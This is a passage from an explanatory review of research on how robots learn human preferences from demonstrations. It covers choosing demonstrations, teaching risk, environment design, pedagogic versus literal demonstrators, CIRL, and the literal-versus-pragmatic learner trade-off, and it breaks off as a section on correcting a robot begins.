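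Ties cause the same failure. If two actions are equally good in some cell and the demonstrations include both, the two inequalities together force an equality. The remaining weights then lie on a flat slice of the space, which has no volume however far it extends. In one example, the algorithm calculated zero uncertainty even though the demonstrations gave no evidence about the relative rewards of red and grey cells. But ties aren't the whole explanation. When Brown and Niekum removed them by using a policy that always picks the same action in a given cell, volume minimisation still chose too few demonstrations in grids with ten or more features.

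The random pairs did surprisingly well. With about as many pairs as SCOT, they led to far more wrong actions, but their policy loss was only 0.015, so most of those mistakes must have reduced the reward only slightly. They also beat volume minimisation on both measures. In these grids, having enough demonstrations mattered more for the reward earned than choosing them carefully.

Both algorithms select the whole set in advance. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) instead lets the teacher observe the learner's current policy before choosing each demonstration, as a driving instructor picks exercises to suit a student's mistakes. If the teacher knows exactly how the learner updates its weights, it can pick the demonstration that brings those weights closest to the target. Under certain conditions, the number of demonstrations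 needed then grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. In a simulated driving task, a simpler version that had only a rough estimate of the learner's policy did nearly as well, and with both versions the learner learned much faster than it did from randomly chosen demonstrations.

### What untrained people choose

All these algorithms need a teacher who knows the true reward function. SCOT takes the true weights as an input, and anyone who could write those down could give them to the robot directly. The algorithms are still useful as a benchmark for roughly how few demonstrations a task requires. They can also be a source of advice for people, who may know what they want without being able to express it as numbers.

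Cakmak and Lopes tested such advice on 80 people recruited online, who each taught one of the four navigation tasks. Participants were told that a robot had to find its way around another planet. They clicked on a square and the software drew the best path from there, so they decided only where demonstrations should start and, in two of the tasks, how many to give. Half were only asked to choose the most informative paths. The other half also read that good paths show the robot every type of terrain and which way to go where several routes are reasonable. The instructions added that a path teaches little if the alternatives are obviously bad.

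The table shows how many people in each group of ten chose an optimal set. Uncertainty is the share of possible weights that still fitted after teaching.

| What the robot had to learn | Optimal, no advice | Optimal, with advice | Uncertainty, no advice | Uncertainty, with advice | Lowest achievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain makes no difference | 3 | 4 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Dark terrain uses ten times the energy | 0 | 4 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.0006 |
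| Two targets are equally valuable | 2 | 6 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.035 |
| One target is worth twice the other | 0 | 3 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.027 |

Overall, 5 of 40 people chose optimally without advice and 17 of 40 with it. Average uncertainty was lower with advice in every task, but with such small groups the difference was statistically significant only for the dark terrain. Even with advice, most people fell well short of the best choice. Some assumed that the longest path would teach the most, while others started very close to the target or gave too few demonstrations. The study suggests that a few sentences of general advice help people choose better examples, but it didn't test whether people would carry out those examples well, because the software did that for them.

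### When the learner cannot see what matters

A well-chosen demonstration can still fail if the learner can't detect the features the demonstrator cares about. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) describes a row of five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, from left to right. An agent must keep moving, so the best policy is to go right and then alternate between the last two cells, earning 0.75 per step on average. Suppose the learner can detect only whether it is in the middle cell, and tries to match how often the demonstrator passes through it. The learner can match this equally well by going left and alternating between the first two cells, which earns −0.75 per step on average.

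The teacher can limit the damage by demonstrating a worse policy. Going to the middle and alternating between it and the cell to its right earns only 0.25 per step. The one other fixed policy that looks the same to the learner alternates between the middle and the cell to its left and earns −0.25 per step, so the worst outcome is much less bad than before.

Haug and colleagues measure this danger with a quantity they call the teaching risk:

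ρ = the largest value of w* · v, over all v that the learner cannot detect

Here w* is the list of true weights, scaled to length 1, and v is a difference in features, of length at most 1. The risk ranges from 0, when the learner can detect everything that affects the reward, to 1, when it can detect nothing that does. In the row of five cells, the risk is 1 because the only feature the learner detects has a weight of zero. Suppose the true weights for a robot carrying coffee are −0.8 for closeness to the laptop and −0.6 for closeness to the person. If the robot has no feature for the person, the teaching risk is 0.6.

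If the learner exactly matches the features it can detect, the difference in true reward between its policy and the teacher's is at most ρ times the distance between their full feature totals. This bound describes the worst case, and in Haug and colleagues' simulations, learners often did well even when ρ was fairly high, though their results varied more.

The teaching risk falls when the learner gets new features, but not when it gets more demonstrations. For a robot, a new feature could mean an extra sensor. Haug and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly adds the available feature that lowers the risk most, and the learner then studies the demonstrations again. In simulated grids, the algorithm clearly outperformed adding features at random and came close to a much slower method that simulated the learner with every possible new feature before choosing one. Like SCOT, it requires the true weights,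 and the teacher must also know which features the learner has.

Learners can also have limits on what they are able or willing to do. Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Learner-aware Teaching*, consider a learner that collects objects but must keep away from certain cells. If the teacher demonstrates the best policy and it goes too near those cells, the learner adopts the closest behaviour its constraint allows, which can be a poor compromise. The learner can get more reward if the teacher instead demonstrates the best policy the learner can follow.

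### Varying the environment

Sometimes no choice of starting point is enough to determine the reward, for example when the laptop is always in the same place. Cao and colleagues proved that two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant, but someone still has to choose the environments.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to square x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from square y, which lies on the way. Moving the walls can show which is true. If the agent heads for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, then y is valuable too, and the distances indicate how valuable.

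An experimenter who could build any environment would need very few to learn how much an agent values each situation. They first offer the agent choices between pairs of situations, many pairs at a time, to find the best and the worst. They then offer it a choice between each remaining situation and a gamble between those two, adjusting the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. Each environment at this stage halves the range of possible values for every situation at once. For 100 situations and a precision of 1%, about 21 environments are enough, provided that the agent behaves optimally and the experimenter sees its complete policy.

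In practice, experimenters can change only some parts of an environment, such as the walls of a maze. For this case, the paper's algorithm chooses the environment in each round that is guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions. In simulated 10 × 10 mazes, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. After 25 rounds, the algorithm's largest error in estimating any square's reward was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two random methods. The largest error was at least 5 for every method that used a single maze.

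Later work shifted the aim from identifying the reward to performing well in new environments, which *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes as its main contribution. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) choose the environment in which the learner's current estimate would probably lose the most reward. This avoids using demonstrations to learn rewards that never affect what anyone should do. They tested the method on a maze with three goals and several squares of lava. In a fixed maze, the demonstrator always walks to the nearest goal, so the learner never finds out about the other two. Three mazes chosen by the algorithm, with two demonstrations in each, revealed all three goals and the lava, while three random mazes did not.

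Their tests on simulated movement tasks suggest that variety itself accounts for much of the benefit. The scores below are for environments the learner had not seen. A score of 100 matches the expert, and 0 is random behaviour. Each method used 50 demonstrations and a version of AIRL to learn a reward.

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
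| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Choosing environments helped in the maze and for the swimmer, but randomly varied environments did at least as well for the other two. Plain behaviour cloning scored 130 for the swimmer, so learning a reward gave no advantage there.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, provide the guarantees that this approach lacked. Their learner has a fixed list of environments. It first requests demonstrations in each one in turn until its reward estimate is reliable enough to guide further choices. It then calculates how strongly the best behaviour in each environment depends on aspects of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. It requests the next demonstration where this dependence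 is strongest, updates its estimate and repeats.

They prove that the learner's policy loss in the worst environment on the list then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The length of the list affects only the first phase. In an environment that isn't on the list, the learner can have a further error if the best behaviour there depends on something that none of the listed environments reveals. More demonstrations can't remove that error, so the choice of which environments to list matters as much as the algorithm that selects from them.

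In a test with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as 100 demonstrations spread evenly over the mazes. The full method caught up with it after about 60, which suggests that the first phase set by the theory is too long. In other simulations, choosing made no difference when all the environments revealed the same things, and it did only slightly better than even rotation when they were all about equally different from one another. The gains were largest when the list mixed near-duplicates with a few unusual environments. With such lists, the worst loss across 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations was 0.13 for the version without a first phase, 0.17 for Kleine Buening and colleagues' method and 0.20 for even rotation.

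Because the learner does the choosing, nobody has to know the true reward in advance. This makes the method more practical than SCOT for teaching real preferences, but so far Villin and colleagues have tested it only in small simulated worlds where the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their demonstrators were also simulated, and followed a version of the Boltzmann model with a known β.

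That assumption affects which environments the algorithm picks. Villin and colleagues' learner often chose mazes with no reachable goal, which Kleine Buening and colleagues had regarded as useless. A simulated demonstrator that can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that all the squares within reach are worth the same. A person might instead give up or keep trying the wall nearest the goal, and the learner could mistake either for a preference.

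## How people demonstrate when they know they are teaching

In Cakmak and Lopes's experiment, people chose where a demonstration began and the software drew the path. Someone who controls the whole movement can also teach through the path. *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes between a literal demonstrator, who does the task well, and a pedagogic demonstrator, who chooses actions partly to inform whoever is watching. In the paper's example, a cook making chicken for dinner washes their hands and carries on, but a cook teaching a complete beginner might make a point of washing them thoroughly in plain view, so that the beginner realises raw meat must not touch other food.

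### A model of showing

Ho and colleagues build their model of a pedagogic demonstrator in three steps.

1. Doing. A person who is only doing the task picks actions according to the Boltzmann model, which gives each trajectory a probability.
2. Observing. An observer assumes that the person is only doing the task, and uses Bayesian IRL to work out how probable each reward function is.
3. Showing. A teacher who knows the true reward function favours trajectories that would lead this observer to it:

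P(trajectory | showing) ∝ P(true reward | trajectory)^α

The probability on the right is the observer's, from the second step. The exponent α, which is separate from β, sets how strongly the teacher favours informative trajectories. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random, and as α grows the teacher becomes more likely to pick the most informative trajectory.

The third step comes from research on how people teach concepts. Suppose someone wants to teach "even numbers" with three examples. If they drew them at random from a finite list of even numbers, with repeats allowed, they would be just as likely to get 2, 2, 2 as 2, 18, 202. But a learner who saw 2, 2, 2 would probably think the concept was "the number 2". Good examples fit the right concept and also count against the wrong ones.

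The same reasoning applies to movements. Suppose a person carries a cup from the middle of a table's near edge to a mat in the far left corner. Another mat lies in the far right corner. The person can go left and then forward, or forward and then left, and the two routes are equally long. A literal demonstrator takes each route 45% of the time and makes a mistake in the remaining 10%. Someone aiming for the right-hand mat occasionally ends up at the left-hand one by mistake, and is more likely to get there by the route that starts forward, because going forward is also a sensible first move towards the right-hand mat.

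| Route to the left-hand mat | Chance if aiming left | Chance if aiming right | Observer's probability of "aiming left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then forward | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Forward, then left | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.92 |

A teacher with α = 1 is only 1.07 times as likely to go left first as to go forward first. With α = 20, the teacher is 3.5 times as likely to go left first. Ho and colleagues prove that this preference holds for any positive α in a small grid with two goals.

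The formula doesn't include how much effort a trajectory takes, so the model predicts that teachers will sometimes loop back to repeat an informative step when extra steps are easy.

### Experiments with goals and coloured tiles

Ho and colleagues tested these predictions on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first experiment, 60 people steered through a grid with three possible goals. (The analysis leaves out one person whose data were incomplete.) The researchers told all of them which goal held the reward. One group earned a bonus for reaching it. The other group's bonus depended on how well a partner who didn't know where the reward was did after seeing their moves.

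For two of the goals, one way of approaching is more informative under the model. People who were showing the task used it 1.82 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task, even though arriving at a goal already reveals its location. For the third goal, the model predicted no difference, but people who were showing the task swerved on more trials (0.83 on average, compared with 0.26). Ho and colleagues suggest that a swerve may make the final, direct move towards the goal easier to notice, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the data.

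The second experiment is closer to teaching a preference, because what people had to convey would also apply in new places. Another 60 people took part, and the analysis covers 58 of them. They crossed a grid to a yellow goal tile. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan could each be safe or carry a 2-point penalty, which makes eight possible reward functions. Everyone first practised with all eight, learning by trial and error which colours were safe and then using that knowledge on a new grid. In the main part, the researchers told people which colours were safe. People in the showing group also knew that another person would watch their moves and then cross a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards their own bonus.

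| Average behaviour | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |
| Share of visits on coloured tiles, after reaching the first one | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Variety of colours visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |

People doing the task took efficient routes, while people showing it went through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, and circled where two safe colours met. The model of showing fitted the second group's behaviour better than a model of someone doing the task with more random errors. The two groups earned about the same number of points because extra steps did not lose points.

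Ho and colleagues then gave the recordings to a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that the person is just doing the task and looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. Its estimates were closer to the true weights when it learned from people who were showing the task than from people who were just doing it. However, the researchers didn't allow the algorithm to give any colour a positive weight. Otherwise, it could have inferred that someone circling on orange tiles liked orange. Pedagogic demonstrations can therefore help a literal learner, but this experiment ruled out one of the most likely misreadings.

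### Why it can pay to demonstrate less well

In the tile game, a detour cost nothing. In a kitchen it takes time and might spill the coffee. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show why a person may still want to make one. They describe teaching as a game between a person and a robot, which they call a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game. It has these parts:

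- a set of situations, and a set of actions for each player
- the probability of each next situation, given the present one and both players' actions
- a reward function that depends on a parameter θ, which describes what the person wants
- a probability distribution over the starting situation and θ, which both players know
- a discount factor.

At the start, only the person sees θ. From then on, both players see the situation and each other's actions, and both receive the person's reward. Sharing the reward doesn't give the robot the person's desires. A robot that watches people make coffee in the morning should help them get coffee, not want coffee itself. The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so a designer doesn't need to add either as a separate goal.

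Learning from demonstration is a version of the game in which the robot learns first and then works alone. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, the person and the robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The person first makes either two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

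A literal demonstrator makes two staples when θ is below 0.5, two paperclips when it is above 0.5, and one of each only when it is exactly 0.5. If a robot that expects this sees two staples, it can infer only that θ is below 0.5. The average of those values is 0.25, so the robot makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, because that is worth 50, while 90 of one kind would be worth 45.

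Now suppose θ is 0.49, so that staples are very slightly better.

| The person makes | Worth | The robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The person gives up 0.02 in the demonstration to gain 4.1 from the robot's work. For any θ, making two staples leads to a total of 92 × (1 − θ), while making one of each leads to 51. The two totals are equal at θ = 41/92, about 0.446. The same calculation for paperclips gives 51/92, about 0.554. The person should therefore make one of each when θ is between these values.

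The robot has no reason to respond differently once it knows the person reasons this way. If the person chooses one of each, the robot now infers that θ is between 0.446 and 0.554, which still averages 0.5. If the person chooses two staples, it infers that θ is below 0.446, so 90 staples are still the best response.

The example proves that doing a task as well as possible isn't always the best way to teach it, but the gain here is small. Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total from 69 to about 69.3, because it changes the result only when the person is nearly indifferent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to depart from expert performance in order to communicate. The software then receives behaviour it wasn't built to interpret, which raises the question of whether a learner should assume that people are teaching.

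### Tailoring a demonstration to the learner

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a clear advantage for teaching in a simulated navigation task. A simulated person steers a robot from the middle of a grid for half the available steps. The robot infers the reward with maximum entropy IRL, then starts from a random cell and acts alone. The true reward is a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, each measuring closeness to a fixed point on the map.

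A literal demonstrator goes straight to the best spot and stays there. In the example that the paper illustrates, the robot learns where that spot is but little else. The other simulated demonstrator takes the robot's method of inference into account. It first calculates the feature totals that the robot would expect, on average, from a person with the true weights. It then chooses the trajectory that maximises

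reward of the trajectory − η × (distance between its feature totals and the expected totals)²

where η sets how much reward the demonstrator will give up to communicate. In the illustrated example, this trajectory visits both of the areas with high rewards, and the robot's estimate is much closer to the truth.

The researchers tested both demonstrators on the same 500 randomly drawn sets of weights. The instructive demonstrations led to lower policy loss and more accurate reward estimates, both with 3 features and with 10. The reward estimates improved more with 3 features, probably because one trajectory can convey three weights more easily than ten.

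The result also depended on the value of β that the robot assumed, and policy loss was lowest at intermediate values. At β = 0, the robot can't learn anything. At very high values, the demonstrator can't show which of the many rewards with the same best route is correct. At intermediate values, the robot expects people to spend some time in the second-best area, and more time the better that area is, so the demonstrator can show how good it is by how long they stay.

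Unlike Cakmak and Lopes's algorithm, this demonstrator can leave the best path, but it also requires knowledge of the true weights and how the learner works. The simulation therefore measures what an ideally informed teacher could achieve, and doesn't show which value of β would suit human teachers.

### When people accept a cost in order to teach

*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) extends the earlier model of showing so that the teacher weighs the downsides of a trajectory against the information it conveys. The paper's coloured-tile experiment has the same design and number of participants as the 2016 one, so it may be the same experiment and shouldn't count as a replication. The paper also adds a test in which human observers watched the 464 recorded demonstrations and judged which colours were safe. The odds of a correct judgement were about 1.5 times as high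 when the person recorded was showing as when they were not.

In a new experiment with 80 people, showing meant losing points. Reaching the goal earned 50 points, each step took away 1, and landing on a red tile took away 10. Green "jumper" tiles sometimes carried people two tiles instead of one. They did this three quarters of the time in rounds with strong jumpers and a quarter of the time in rounds with weak ones. Everyone knew which kind they had. People in the showing group also won or lost 50 points depending on whether a partner watching them could tell if the jumpers were strong or weak.

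People who knew they were teaching made about 0.7 more jumps per round than people who were just doing the task, and a larger share of their jumps risked landing on a red tile. A risky jump can be informative even when it fails, because someone who knows that the jumpers are weak has little reason to try it. The attempt therefore suggests that the jumpers are strong, but only to an observer who thinks about what the person was trying to do. When Ho and colleagues simulated a teacher whose observers only kept track of where each jump landed, the teacher jumped more often but didn't take more risks. The participants did take more risks, which suggests that they expected observers to infer their intentions.

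The teaching demonstrations also worked, more than doubling the odds of a correct answer among 320 new observers. However, the demonstrators were teaching how the tiles worked, not what anyone wanted. The experiment therefore supports the account of how people teach, but it didn't test whether such demonstrations help a learner infer a preference.

Some people perform a task in the ordinary way even when they know they are teaching. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) paired participants for ten rounds of a game in which each object was worth +1 or −1 according to a hidden rule about its colour, shape and fill. The teacher could see these values. After each of the learner's attempts, some teachers replayed the level as a demonstration, while others sent written messages. In the second of two experiments, 1,078 of 1,430 demonstrations (75%) achieved the highest possible score,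 so most teachers taught by doing the task as well as they could.

A top score doesn't rule out teaching, because a person can choose the more informative of two equally good routes, as people did in the grid with three goals. Still, large detours were clearly less common than one might expect from the tile experiment. The difference may be due to what people lost by taking a detour. Detours carried no penalty in the tile game, and in the jumper game a partner's correct answer was worth far more than a few extra steps. In Sumers and colleagues' game, a teacher who took a detour to make a point would usually have had to leave good objects behind.

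People who learned from demonstrations also tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one. When the rule was moderately complex, teachers who demonstrated found the game easy, but their learners found it hard. Teachers may therefore not realise that a demonstration that felt straightforward to them has given the learner the wrong idea.

### From grids to robots and other AI systems

Showing was easier in Ho and colleagues' grids than it would be with a household robot. Participants knew every possibility the learner had to choose between, and in the tile game they had just spent eight rounds in the learner's position. They moved one tile at a time, so nobody could mistake an unsteady hand for a signal. The researchers also told them which colours were safe, so they didn't have to work out their own preferences first. Someone guiding a robot arm often doesn't know which features the robot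 has or what it is unsure about, and an exaggerated curve around the laptop may look much like a clumsy one. The grid experiments are therefore good evidence that people change their behaviour when they teach, but weak evidence of how much a household robot would gain from this. Intending to teach is also not enough, since *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) finds that demonstrations which complete a task can still teach a robot badly.

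People do adapt to physical learners. *Moving higher and higher* describes research on "motionese", the exaggerated movements caregivers make when showing things to infants, and reports that robots could use such cues to decide what to imitate. In *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them*, Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues (2014) asked 59 adults with almost no experience of robots to teach a full-size humanoid eight everyday actions, such as cleaning a window or hanging up a phone. After each demonstration, the robot either copied the object's path or moved the object straight to its final position. Participants could then demonstrate the action again.

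On average, people demonstrated an action 1.56 times when the robot copied the path and 2.64 times when it reproduced only the end point. The number rose to 2.99 when the robot skipped the path of an action such as wiping, where the movement is what matters. The robot's gaze also affected people's first demonstration of each action, which lasted 9.0 seconds on average when its eyes followed the object and 6.7 seconds when it stared at a fixed point. But first demonstrations lasted 8.9 seconds when its gaze shifted at random, so people may have been responding more to apparent attention than to signs of understanding. The robot didn't learn anything in this study, so we can't tell whether the longer and more frequent demonstrations would have taught it better.

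Researchers can ask people to focus their demonstrations on particular aspects of a task. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), participants guided a robot arm that was learning to carry a mug of coffee. The researchers gave them four aims: keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from electronics and away from people. They then asked for demonstrations that focused on "just what the robot doesn't understand". A person following this instruction might lift the mug well above the table to make its distance from the laptop obvious. A learner that treated this as the person's ordinary way of carrying a mug could conclude that they hardly care about height.

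Teaching can also change which preferences people act on. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) describes five studies using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and the sums ranged from $1 to $6, according to the researchers' university (WashU Arts & Sciences). The researchers told some participants that their decisions would train an AI system to play the game. These participants were consistently more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when this cost them money.

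Ho and colleagues' model doesn't cover this change. Its teacher has a fixed reward function and looks for the clearest way to convey it, whereas these players seem to have acted on the values they wanted the AI system to have. Their decisions may be better training data than their everyday choices for a system meant to act fairly towards others, but they are misleading for one meant to predict what the players would accept themselves. Designers of a demonstration protocol also can't assume that people will return to their usual behaviour once the teaching ends, since the participants kept insisting on fairness even after the researchers told them that their decisions no longer trained the AI.

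## What the learner should assume about the demonstrator

A recording rarely shows whether the person was teaching or just doing the task, but the learner's software has to assume something about it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which wrong assumption is worse. They compare a literal learner, which assumes that the person is just doing the task, with a pragmatic learner, which assumes that the person is trying to teach it. (They call the pragmatic learner a pedagogic robot.)

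In one example, a robot watches someone walk to a destination and has to work out whether people may walk on the grass. It already knows that they may use the pavement. If the grass is off limits, everyone takes the pavement. If walking on the grass is allowed, a literal demonstrator takes each route half the time, because both are equally good. A pedagogic demonstrator always takes the grass, because taking the pavement would leave the robot unsure whether the grass is allowed.

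Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees the person take the pavement. For a literal learner, the probability that people may use the grass becomes

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3

A pragmatic learner gives a probability of 0 to the grass being allowed, because a teacher who could use the grass would have done so. If the person was teaching, the literal learner is too cautious, since it still gives this possibility a one-in-three chance when it could have ruled it out. But the pragmatic learner is overconfident if the person was just walking, and no number of later walks could correct it, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of 0. A learner that allows for occasional mistakes by the teacher avoids an exact 0, but it still needs much more evidence to recover.

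### Ranking the four pairs

Milli and Dragan prove a ranking that holds in any game where the person and the learner share a payoff. The payoff can be the reward the learner goes on to earn or the accuracy of its inference. Writing U(person, learner) for the average payoff, the ranking is

U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic)

The proof needs one assumption for each inequality, from left to right:

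1. The pragmatic learner responds to a pedagogic person as well as any learner could, so a literal learner can't do better with that person.
2. When the learner is literal, a person who tries to teach does at least as well as one who doesn't. The person's teaching can be far from perfect, as long as it doesn't make things worse.
3. The literal learner responds to a literal person as well as any learner could, so a pragmatic learner can't do better with that person.

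The table applies this to the grass. The error is the squared difference between 1 and the probability that the learner gives to the truth, averaged over the two possibilities.

| Person | Learner | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.06 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.17 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 0.25 |

A designer can't decide which learner to build from the ranking alone, because the designer can't control what people do. The choice depends on how much error each learner makes with each kind of person, and on how common each kind is. In the grass example, switching from a literal to a pragmatic learner reduces the error by 0.06 if the person is teaching and increases it by 0.08 if they aren't. The switch therefore lowers the average error only if more than 60% of people teach.

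### What happened with real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested both learners on recordings from Ho and colleagues' tile experiment, where some people were showing a partner which colours were safe and others were just crossing the grid. Each learner had to pick the correct reward function out of eight. The pragmatic learner modelled people as getting a bonus for actions that raise a literal learner's belief in the true reward function, using settings that Ho's team had already fitted to human demonstrations.

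As the ranking predicts, the pragmatic learner did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal learner did with people who were teaching. But when people were teaching, the literal learner was also slightly more accurate than the pragmatic one, the opposite of what the theory predicts. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but it means the pragmatic assumption brought no visible benefit even with people who were teaching, where it should help most.

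When Milli and Dragan simulated people who followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pragmatic learner did better than the literal learner, as expected, so the problem was the difference between the model and real people. One explanation is that people vary in how much they teach. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those who were meant to be teaching. In a simulated group where 70% of people taught and the rest didn't, the pragmatic learner's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. The result was the same when each simulated person switched between teaching and not teaching from one action to the next, as often as the real participants seemed to.

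This explains only part of the gap. At 90%, the pragmatic learner would still have beaten the literal one, so people must also depart from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan haven't identified. They regard these unknown departures as the main reason to prefer a literal learner.

As in Ho and colleagues' own analysis, no colour could have a positive value, which kept the literal learner from misreading people who circled on safe tiles. With a wider set of possible rewards, a literal learner might have done much worse with people who were teaching. Even so, this is the only comparison in this section that used real people's demonstrations to test the two assumptions against each other, and it favours the literal assumption when nobody knows whether the demonstrators were teaching.

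### Better predictions can lead to worse inferences

Milli and Dragan found that a more accurate model of people did not improve the pragmatic learner's performance. They tried a mixture of the literal and pedagogic models, which was far better than either model alone at predicting the actions of people who were teaching.

They also prove that a model which predicts people better can make a learner worse at inferring what they want. Their proof uses abstract data, but the numbers could describe nine people carrying a mug across the kitchen:

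| Path taken | People who want the mug kept low | People who want it kept away from the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 0 |
| Middle | 1 | 2 |
| Wide | 0 | 4 |

Suppose two models make the same predictions about people who want the mug kept low but differ about people who care about the laptop. The accurate model predicts that people who care about the laptop take the middle path one third of the time and the wide path two thirds of the time, which matches the data. The inaccurate model reverses these numbers, so the nine recordings are four times as probable under the accurate model. But when someone takes the middle path, a learner using the accurate model gives even odds to the two preferences, while a learner using the inaccurate model gives a probability of two thirds to the laptop. Two of the three people who took the middle path did care about the laptop, so the inaccurate model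 leads to better inferences overall.

It does so because its error cancels out an error in the learner's starting odds. The learner starts with even odds, although twice as many people care about the laptop as about keeping the mug low. If the learner started with the right odds, the accurate model would also arrive at two thirds. Correcting one of a learner's assumptions can therefore make its conclusions worse if another is still wrong.

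### The case for pragmatic learners

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) argues that robots should interpret people's actions pragmatically, because people naturally teach through what they do and expect others to notice. In the paper's simulated kitchen, a person and a robot cook a meal together, but only the person knows the recipe. In one example, the person wants soup while the robot believes they want salad. On the second turn, the person waits. A literal robot assumes that people act as if it already knew the recipe, and it never discovers its mistake. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach to remove any doubt, so it switches to soup.

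With four possible recipes and a simulated person with β = 5, the pragmatic approach led to the right meal 97% of the time and the literal approach 46% of the time. With a much less reliable person (β = 1), the figures were 29% and 24%. However, the comparison changes the person as well as the robot, because the pragmatic robot worked with someone who took its beliefs into account and the literal robot worked with someone who ignored them. The simulation therefore doesn't test a pragmatic robot with a literal person, the pair that Milli and Dragan worry about most.

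Fisac and colleagues also point out that a signal can have more than one reasonable meaning. If a person has a blue button and a red button, pressing blue could mean "pick up the blue object", but it could equally mean "pick up the red object" if the person and the robot both expect that. Pragmatic interpretation works only when they follow the same convention.

Training can teach one artificial agent to demonstrate a goal clearly and another to infer it. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) describes a table with a green and a red block close together and a blue one further away. A teacher who wants blue next to green could move the blue block, but it would end up near the red one too. Moving the green block to the blue one makes the goal clear. In a simulated block-stacking task, the teacher and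 learner each earned a bonus during training when they could infer their own goal from their own movements. This sped up learning, especially with few demonstrations. The teacher also told the learner whether each guess was right, which a recording can't do.

Brown and Niekum bring the pragmatic assumption to recorded demonstrations. Their algorithm, Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL (BIO-IRL), looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrations seem both good and well chosen. It adds a factor to the usual Bayesian formula:

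P(demonstrations | reward) ∝ exp(−λ × gap) × P(action 1 | reward) × P(action 2 | reward) × …

For each candidate reward function, the software first runs SCOT, an algorithm for choosing small sets of demonstrations, to find what an ideal teacher of that reward would have shown. The gap is the difference between how closely the real demonstrations determine the best policy and how closely an equal number of ideal ones do. λ represents how confident the designer is that the person chose the examples carefully. At λ = 0, the method is ordinary Bayesian IRL.

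In the garden example, a demonstrator who goes round the garden when the detour adds 2 minutes shows an ordinary learner only that the penalty for crossing is at least 2. A learner that expects well-chosen examples can also infer that the penalty is probably not much more than 2, because if it were 10, a good teacher would have started where the detour would add nearly 10 minutes.

Brown and Niekum tested BIO-IRL on a simulated task of moving balls into four bins, with 50 randomly drawn sets of preferences. BIO-IRL learned from fewer demonstrations than ordinary Bayesian IRL, but SCOT had chosen those demonstrations, so they matched BIO-IRL's assumptions exactly. Cakmak and Lopes found that people choose demonstrations less well, even when given advice. If the walker in the garden started from wherever they were standing, BIO-IRL could badly underestimate how much they mind crossing.

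### The inference ceiling

The literal assumption can also leave a person unable to correct a robot. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a structure. Only the person knows which of two shapes it should become. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player has one left to add. One shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

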